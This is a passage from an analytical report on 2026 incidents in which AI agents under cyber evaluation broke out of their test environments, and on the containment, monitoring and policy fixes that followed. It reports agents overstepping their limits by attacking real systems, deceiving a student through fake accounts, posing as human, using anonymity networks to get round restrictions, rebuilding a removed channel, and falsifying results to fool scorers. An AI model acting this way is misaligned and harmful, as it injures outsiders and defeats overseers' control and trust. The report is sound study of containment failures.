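It makes sense to treat the partner's environment as part of the lab's boundary, because the lab decides whether to supply a model without its usual safeguards and can refuse until someone has shown that the test is isolated. The lab may also have the best evidence of a failure. Anthropic discovered the break-ins by reading its own transcripts, after Irregular had missed them.

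A lab can't take over everything, though. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which leaves little time for a long inspection. Outside testing is also valuable because the lab does not control it, and a lab that could redesign the tasks or influence the scoring would weaken that independence. The lab can check the network connections without doing either.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than as separate model failures. This account explains why several labs had trouble at once, but it leaves out the differences Anthropic found between models and the role of Anthropic's own testing software, which stopped Opus 4.6 from quitting.

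Other evaluators may not have the same problem. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. But METR had made a different configuration mistake by accidentally exposing an endpoint. In May, attackers probing its public systems tried to use that endpoint to reach internal data. They failed, and METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

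## What happened when testers allowed internet access

Unlike the labs that used Irregular, which believed their tests were offline, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access in July 2026. No barrier separated the agents from outsiders, so whether they interfered with outsiders depended on how the models behaved and who was monitoring them.

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an older cyber range with a new, harder one. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for these runs. Each agent had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models tested, reports that the instructions named the networks agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI meant agents to use the internet for downloading tools, but it didn't tell them so. AISI explained that it hadn't been clear that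 models with safety training needed such an instruction.

AISI also mistakenly gave agents on the harder range the prompt for the easier one, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that this error put the intended first target off limits in the two most serious runs. An agent that obeyed this prompt could not finish the task and should have stopped. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it also saw agents overstep in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

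### Rates for each model

AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that would fit the result if the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unauthorised action | Rate | Range that would fit |
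|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Some runs affected others. One Mythos 5 agent left a working credential in public, and agents in other runs found it and used it to take over an account. Agents also left operational instructions for one another in a shared repository. GPT-5.6 Sol's run involved two actions, one of which began with a token left behind by another lab's agent, evidently Mythos 5. In the other, it made a server holding attack material reachable from the internet, though there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. If Mythos 5 had left nothing behind, fewer than 10 runs might have gone wrong.

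Mythos 5 still looks worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two had been equally likely to overstep, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs with overstepping only about 2% of the time, although the shared account makes that calculation less reliable. The other five models never overstepped, but this is weaker evidence because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that oversteps in one run out of ten would complete nine runs without overstepping about 39% of the time. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 also combines runs with a broken task and runs with a working one.

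In AISI's tests, agents overstepped in about 8% of runs across all models, while Anthropic's first review found break-ins in one of every 23,500 runs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because all of AISI's runs had a live internet connection and AISI also counted lesser acts than break-ins, such as deceptively opening accounts.

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, took a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That explains why an agent would attack something, but not why AISI found no unauthorised action in the other 112 runs, which had the same access and also involved hacking.

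### How outsiders stopped the malicious code

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms associated with the fictional network, and coincidental matches led it to two real developers and a program that had nothing to do with the test. It wrongly concluded that getting malicious code into the program would help it enter the range.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the code. He had turned to open-source projects after more than 20 internship rejections, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). When he posted a warning on the project's page, two accounts, both controlled by the agent, replied that he was mistaken. Demir began to doubt himself, but he ran the code in an isolated container, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help check it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the code for security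 reasons.

Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have caught it alone. The decision came after a public argument started by a stranger who was there mainly because he needed something for his CV.

Demir's container also mattered. The agent could briefly run commands inside it while he tested the code, but it obtained no credentials and did not get out. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, the scanner that ran Mythos 5's package exposed working credentials. The same model got strangers to run its code in both cases, and the harm depended on what their systems let it access.

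GitHub's defences held as well. In another run, code from Mythos 5 ran in at least 53 containers that GitHub operates, and AISI found no evidence that it escaped from them or compromised the underlying infrastructure. GitHub later suspended the account, and the agent appealed while posing as a human.

GitHub's restrictions helped AISI discover the problem. The agent tried to get round some of them by using an anonymity network, which disguises where internet traffic comes from, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged that traffic on 28 July. AISI had no monitor that could block an agent's actions as they happened, so without GitHub's restrictions it might have discovered the problem much later.

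These outsiders are good evidence that the ecosystem can act as a safeguard, but AISI called the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance. AISI also could not determine whether the developers had opened the files the agent sent them, two of which were malicious. Its investigation found no real-world harm, though this does not prove that none occurred.

In Varian's terms, review of a public project is close to a best-shot defence, because one careful person can alert everyone. That advantage shrinks if an agent approaches many projects. If each project had a 95% chance of rejecting malicious code, an agent that tried 50 of them would have a 92% chance of getting it into at least one. Gooding says that volunteers are already short of time, and that agents can now fake the signals maintainers rely on, such as a contributor's history and other users' approval.

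### Knowing the rules and breaking them

AISI could not tell how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real people. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief can't fully explain those attacks.

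The investigation found similar results in models from several companies, though Mythos 5 was particularly prone to the problem. This supports a claim by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He told Scientific American that labs have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop such behaviour but still cannot.

OpenAI's agents also recognised limits they then ignored. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began. More than 90% quickly joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. They realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group cheat and were inclined to help their peers.

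A model's ability to recognise a boundary is a weak safeguard unless recognition changes what the model does. Invalid justifications also make monitoring harder. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that they could mislead whoever reads the model's reasoning, as happened when Anthropic tried a monitor on the PyPI run.

### OpenAI's tests after the breach

After the July attack, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this rate was more than a hundredfold lower with its production instructions and software than with the simpler instructions it uses when evaluating research models.

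OpenAI attributes this reduction to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to Codex, its coding agent, in another. The Codex instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the original rate or the number of runs alongside the result. It also doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. If the instructions caused most of the reduction, testers could add them with little effort.

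A hundredfold reduction might not have protected Hugging Face. It would have cut the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack to about seven, and a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face tokens and the first way to make the company's servers disclose internal data. But seven agents would have had much less help from one another, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

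The result may not apply to the research model that led the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not query that model during their investigation, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Unless OpenAI restored access for the new evaluation, the hundredfold figure must come from other models.

OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records from the attack. In Codex, this second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before the agent carries them out, and can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. The company's classifiers would also have flagged high-risk ExploitGym work, but they are less useful here because a filter that blocks hacking in general would stop the authorised test along with the attack.

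### The weakness of hindsight

OpenAI may well be right that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But the models got out three days before that breach, so they could still have been out for nearly two days before the alert.

A retrospective result like this is weaker evidence than a test OpenAI had set up beforehand. OpenAI says it improved its ability to find this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". If it used the incident to improve a monitor, whether the monitor detects that same incident is a poor test of whether it would catch a new one.

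Records of an attack also can't show how often a monitor would flag harmless runs. If it flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would have 200 false alarms to investigate, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. Staff who regularly dismiss false alarms may also dismiss a real one by mistake.

A recorded agent also can't react to interference. If the automatic reviewer had blocked an action in July, the agent could have tried something else, and the old record doesn't show what that would have been. When OpenAI removed the message board its agents had been using, for example, the agents built another by a different method.

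The records themselves are in some doubt. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents' transcripts contained falsified results, all apparently small trials aimed at fooling the automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a different record from the one the investigators read. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside their agreed scope.

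A better test would choose the monitor, the model and the definition of success before it began. OpenAI could then run new tasks with the monitor on, include many harmless runs, and count both misses and false alarms.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the summer's incidents was that nobody was monitoring the models. Live monitoring would probably have shortened AISI's incident considerably. But OpenAI staff let their run continue after the alarm of 27 June, so monitoring can contain a model only if someone acts on the alerts or the system stops the run automatically.

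### Models outside tests

AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. It ran the models in configurations that customers cannot buy, and few people give a chatbot a hacking task, days to work on it and no filters. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 therefore does not show how often a model would overstep in public use.

AISI's runs can't isolate the cause either, because AISI set out to compare two ranges and had no matching runs with clear rules about the internet or a live monitor. The runs show that a model can deceive real people without being told to, but not how much either measure would have helped.

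Some of the conditions AISI blames occur in ordinary work. Gooding notes that software agents regularly deal with incomplete or conflicting instructions. The behaviour also does not require a hacking task. In May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the linked files, so it tried to break through the package service to reach them.

A small test can also miss behavior that is rare but would matter in public use. If a model overstepped once in 10,000 runs, a test of 44 runs would almost certainly find no cases, but a million runs would produce about 100.

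Newer models have behaved better in tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being tested. If awareness is the reason, good conduct in a test is weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated, because Mythos 5 often attacked when its own answers acknowledged that real people would suffer.

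## Which repairs have worked, and who can make them

By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had changed how they test dangerous models, but they had published far more about how they designed the changes than about the results. The best measurements come from internet companies, whose repairs are older and affect millions of accounts at once.

### Cutting off the network

OpenAI's main repair deals with the transitive access that let its agents out in July. According to its technical report, OpenAI bans direct and transitive internet access for high-risk work and enforces the ban with technical controls. When agents doing that work need internet material, they can get it only from a cached service. Other research projects can fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the case.

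Two layers of network controls enforce the ban, one around each sandbox and the other around the wider cluster of machines. OpenAI wants each layer to work even if the other fails. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing every supporting service that agents can still reach, so that they can't use any of them to bypass the controls.

OpenAI was still putting this design in place when it described it in August, and the following month an agent got online from a training sandbox. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that OpenAI suspended training of its advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, OpenAI reported that its strongest models had found new routes to the internet while testing the new boundaries. It is better to find these routes in OpenAI's own tests than to have a model find them during an evaluation, but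 finding some doesn't show how many remain. OpenAI has also had little time since October to build a record of runs in which no model gets out.

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber evaluations offline by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the organisation should verify this before every evaluation. Anthropic follows the same rules internally, and had resumed outside cyber tests under them by the end of August.

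Anthropic also scanned recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software to reach something forbidden. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. The scan is a useful baseline, but it covers runs from before the repairs, so it can't show whether they worked.

AISI chose a more flexible rule. Its testers must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in its cyber ranges. AISI also promised to add the fine-grained network controls it already used in its other evaluations. By 1 October it had added them to the ranges with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and it called this the first phase of the work.

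### What an offline test loses

Irregular argues that some tests need a live network because real attackers use one, and that without controlled access "threat scenarios lose fidelity". But according to Semafor's source, Irregular will keep its own tests offline until it has a new process for containing models.

The argument is sound in principle, but Irregular gives no example of a model that scored differently offline. Running the same tasks with and without internet access would show how much a test loses offline. The loss probably depends on what the access is for. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, but testers can put many tools in the sandbox beforehand. A test of whether a model can manipulate strangers or misuse a live website is harder to move offline, because testers would have to simulate the people or the site convincingly.

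Internet access can also make a test less accurate. Draft US government guidance on evaluations warns that models may search for the answers online, according to Executive Gov. Kimi K3 did this when it fetched its answers from GitHub. When a model does this, its score partly measures how well it can search.

The three organisations give up different amounts of realism. OpenAI's cached service should let an agent read a software manual but not open an account on a live site. Anthropic's default also prevents the agent from looking things up, unless the partner has put reference material in the sandbox. Anthropic will consider exceptions, and works with the partner to decide whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that went out of bounds. AISI's rule gives up the least realism because a test can still go online if there is a good enough reason, but outsiders then depend on AISI's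 network controls and monitoring.

### Stopping a run in time

OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof of danger.

If OpenAI meets both targets, a run should stop about an hour after the monitor detects the behaviour. OpenAI took five and a half hours on 19 July and two and a half hours in September. A large group of agents could still take well over a hundred actions in an hour at the pace Hugging Face recorded in July.

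In August, OpenAI was still developing a way to stop evaluations across the company by the type of work, agent or task. It was also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered an alert.

Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. When the classifier flags one of these, the system automatically blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic explained this design in August but didn't give the classifier's error rate. That rate matters because a missed action could reach an outsider, while a false alarm would end a legitimate test and might make a model look less capable.

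AISI has also introduced live monitoring, which it lacked in July. In *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian officials advise testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns and to give agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. A rehearsal would at least let a lab measure, before an emergency, how long a shutdown takes.

### Clearer instructions and better training

Anthropic asks its partners to phrase a test's limits as instructions. If somebody leaves a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution.

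Both changes barely make the tests less realistic. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, models overstepped less if they saw a notice forbidding access or had permission to quit a broken test, which is some evidence that the changes help. The effect could be smaller in new tests, because the replays used known failures.

Only a lab can repair a model's training, but the repair benefits every partner that runs the model in a sandbox. Anthropic suspects that some of its models learned to overstep in training environments that rewarded cheating. It froze changes to these environments for about a month in April, flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings and left flawed environments in training.

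To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. It then put the model into simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outsiders. The version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

This is one of the few controlled comparisons supporting any of the labs' repairs. It is good evidence that bad training environments can cause this kind of behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much Anthropic gained by cleaning up its own environments, because the experiment used a high concentration of flawed ones, and Claude still broke into outside systems in 2026.

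### Safer defaults from cloud providers

In April 2023, AWS began blocking public access by default on all new storage buckets, where customers keep files. New buckets were already private, but an owner could expose one with a single wrong setting. Now the owner has to remove the block before making a bucket public.

The evidence that safer defaults reduce misconfiguration is indirect. They may explain part of the decline in Verizon's 2024 report, but most of that decline came too early to be due to AWS's new default, because the report's data ended in October 2023, about half a year after the change. The new default also didn't apply to existing buckets. If customers replaced a fifth of their buckets each year, about half of the old ones would still be in use three years later.

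The evidence for multifactor authentication is much stronger. Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in its version and reported in February 2022 that the number of compromised accounts among them had fallen by half. The Microsoft study *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., 2023) compared business accounts with and without the protection. It estimated that multifactor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked.

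Google's lower figure may be the better guide to what a compulsory rule achieves. Google changed the setting for people who had not chosen it and compared the same people before and after. The Microsoft team compared accounts that differed in other ways too, since an organisation that turns on the protection may also be more careful about everything else. Google was also already challenging many suspicious logins, so the extra step had less left to prevent.

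Nearly everyone can end up complying with a compulsory rule. In 2023, GitHub began requiring multifactor authentication for people who contribute code, and about 95% of those who received the requirement that year complied. Snowflake made multifactor authentication the default for human users of new accounts in October 2024, after the thefts from its customers.

Multifactor authentication would have blocked only some of the routes AI models took in 2026. It could have stopped a model that guessed or found a person's password, as Gemini did. It would not have protected the 14 Hugging Face tokens, because programs use tokens to log in without a person present. It also can't help where an owner requires no login.

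### Cancelling leaked keys

A provider can also make a leaked key useless before its owner knows about the leak. GitHub scans public code for keys in formats it recognises and reports each one to the company that issued it. Some issuers cancel the key automatically. AWS instead restricts what the key can do and tells the customer. This is less disruptive, because cancelling a key also stops any legitimate program that depends on it. Since early 2024, GitHub has also blocked recognisable keys by default when someone tries to publish them.

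These measures work only on keys that the scanner can identify. GitGuardian classed 58% of the secrets it found in 2024 as generic, meaning that nothing in their format linked them to a particular service, as with an ordinary database password. If no issuer can recognise generic secrets, automatic cancellation could cover at most 42% of leaks.

Most of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked four years later, so the system evidently misses a great deal. That finding doesn't measure how well automatic cancellation works where it applies, because an issuer that cancels a key within minutes may do so before GitGuardian can confirm that it was valid. A fair test would compare how long keys keep working when their issuers cancel automatically and when their issuers only send a warning.

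When a generic secret leaks, its owner usually has to act, and a warning often isn't enough to make that happen. A provider can help by issuing keys that expire after a few hours or days. A leaked key then stops working even if nobody finds the leak, although customers have to change any program that relies on a permanent key.

### Basic security for everyone else

After its July incident, AISI urged organisations to require Cyber Essentials throughout their supply chains. The British government launched this certification scheme in 2014. It covers five basics: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control, and malware protection.

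The government says that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. But that figure compares organisations that chose to certify with others that did not, and the first group was probably more careful to begin with. A trial that offered certification to randomly chosen companies would show how much of the difference is due to the controls. The government's 2024 impact evaluation also relied heavily on what certified organisations said about the scheme, and most of them believed that it protected them against common attacks.

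In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University evaluated the scheme's controls more directly. They took 200 known software flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and assessed whether the controls would protect small companies against them. The controls fully or partly mitigated nearly all of the flaws. This finding applies to companies that use the controls properly. Much of the protection comes from prompt updates, which don't help against zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists.

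In the government's 2025 survey, only about 3% of British businesses said they followed Cyber Essentials. If the scheme removes 92% of the weak systems at those businesses, and they started out no better than the rest, the total number of weak systems would fall by less than 3%. If one system in 1,000 was weak before the scheme, a model that scanned 9,000 systems afterward would still have a 99.98% chance of finding at least one weak system.

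Certification is still worthwhile for the company that gets it. Its defences help if it is itself the target, or if it happens to share a name with a fictional company, although a model looking for any open machine would use another.

### How fast each party can act

| Who acted | Repair | Time taken | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Stopped its test runs | About an hour after the alert | One evaluation |
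| Anthropic | Set new rules and resumed outside cyber tests | Less than six weeks | Partners testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards |
| AISI | Added network controls, live monitoring and task checks | About nine weeks | Its own evaluations |
| Google | Enrolled users in multifactor authentication | Less than a year | More than 150 million people |
| Owners of leaked secrets | Cancelled them | Up to 36% gone in three to four years | GitGuardian's sample from 2022 |

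A lab can close a connection in hours or days, but it needs longer to build a repair it can rely on. OpenAI's quick rebuild of its package service in early July contained agents for less than two days. The slower repairs in the table include checks that somebody had to design, install and test.

Unrelated customers are slow to make repairs because millions of people have to learn that a repair is needed, and some never will, though each repair may take only minutes. A provider that controls the setting, as Google did, can avoid most of that delay. It has less power over a customer's own code or a customer's decision to make an application public.

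The lab is the obvious party to act first because it can act fastest, but its repairs protect outsiders only from its own models. A cloud provider that makes its default settings safer protects its customers from every lab's models and from human criminals.

### Auditors and official guidance

Rules could spread a good repair from one lab to the others, but most rules issued since August 2026 are voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies made commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

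*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The audits have therefore not yet taken place. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the deal's terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

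An auditor could help with containment by checking that a test environment is offline and that someone can stop a run. But to catch an error like Irregular's, the auditor would have to inspect the partner's machines as well as the lab's. Irregular did not sign the accord, so a lab that wants its auditor to inspect Irregular's machines may need to include that right in their contract.

The most detailed US guidance on these incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the NSA, CISA and NIST, the US government's standards institute. The agencies recommend limiting agents to a strict list of permitted network destinations where possible, sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and preparing ways to shut agents down quickly. They tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

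NIST, NSA and CISA also advise labs to notify the government of an incident, coordinate with affected third parties and give them a channel for reporting it. A company in Hugging Face's position would then know whom to contact, if it could tell which lab the agent came from.

Their definitions could improve the statistics too. They define a "near-miss" as something that creates a foreseeable risk of an incident but doesn't lead to one. A test with an accidental internet connection would arguably qualify even if the model never used the connection. If labs reported near-misses consistently, outsiders could see how often connections stay open, which Anthropic's count of break-ins doesn't measure.

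All ten of the agencies' practices are voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AISI offers to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to make them compulsory either. Voluntary guidance can keep up with a fast-moving field, and most large labs have a reason to follow it after such a public failure. It is least effective when a lab decides the cost or delay isn't worth it.

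### European duties on suppliers

The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud providers and many other organisations to manage their security risks, including those from their suppliers, though lawmakers wrote it with ordinary cyber risks in mind. These organisations must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The directive generally excludes small companies, so it would miss many of the cloud customers whose settings matter.

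The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets stricter rules for banks and insurers. It lets European supervisors inspect technology suppliers that the financial system depends on and recommend changes. In November 2025 they named 19 such suppliers, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. If a provider's default settings repeatedly exposed banks, supervisors could raise the problem with the provider instead of fining banks individually, as the OCC fined Capital One.

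The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to regulating defaults directly. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers of software and connected devices to sell them with secure default settings from December 2027. It mostly leaves standalone cloud services to NIS2, and it exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A free benchmark application that a small research team runs on a rented platform could fall outside both laws.
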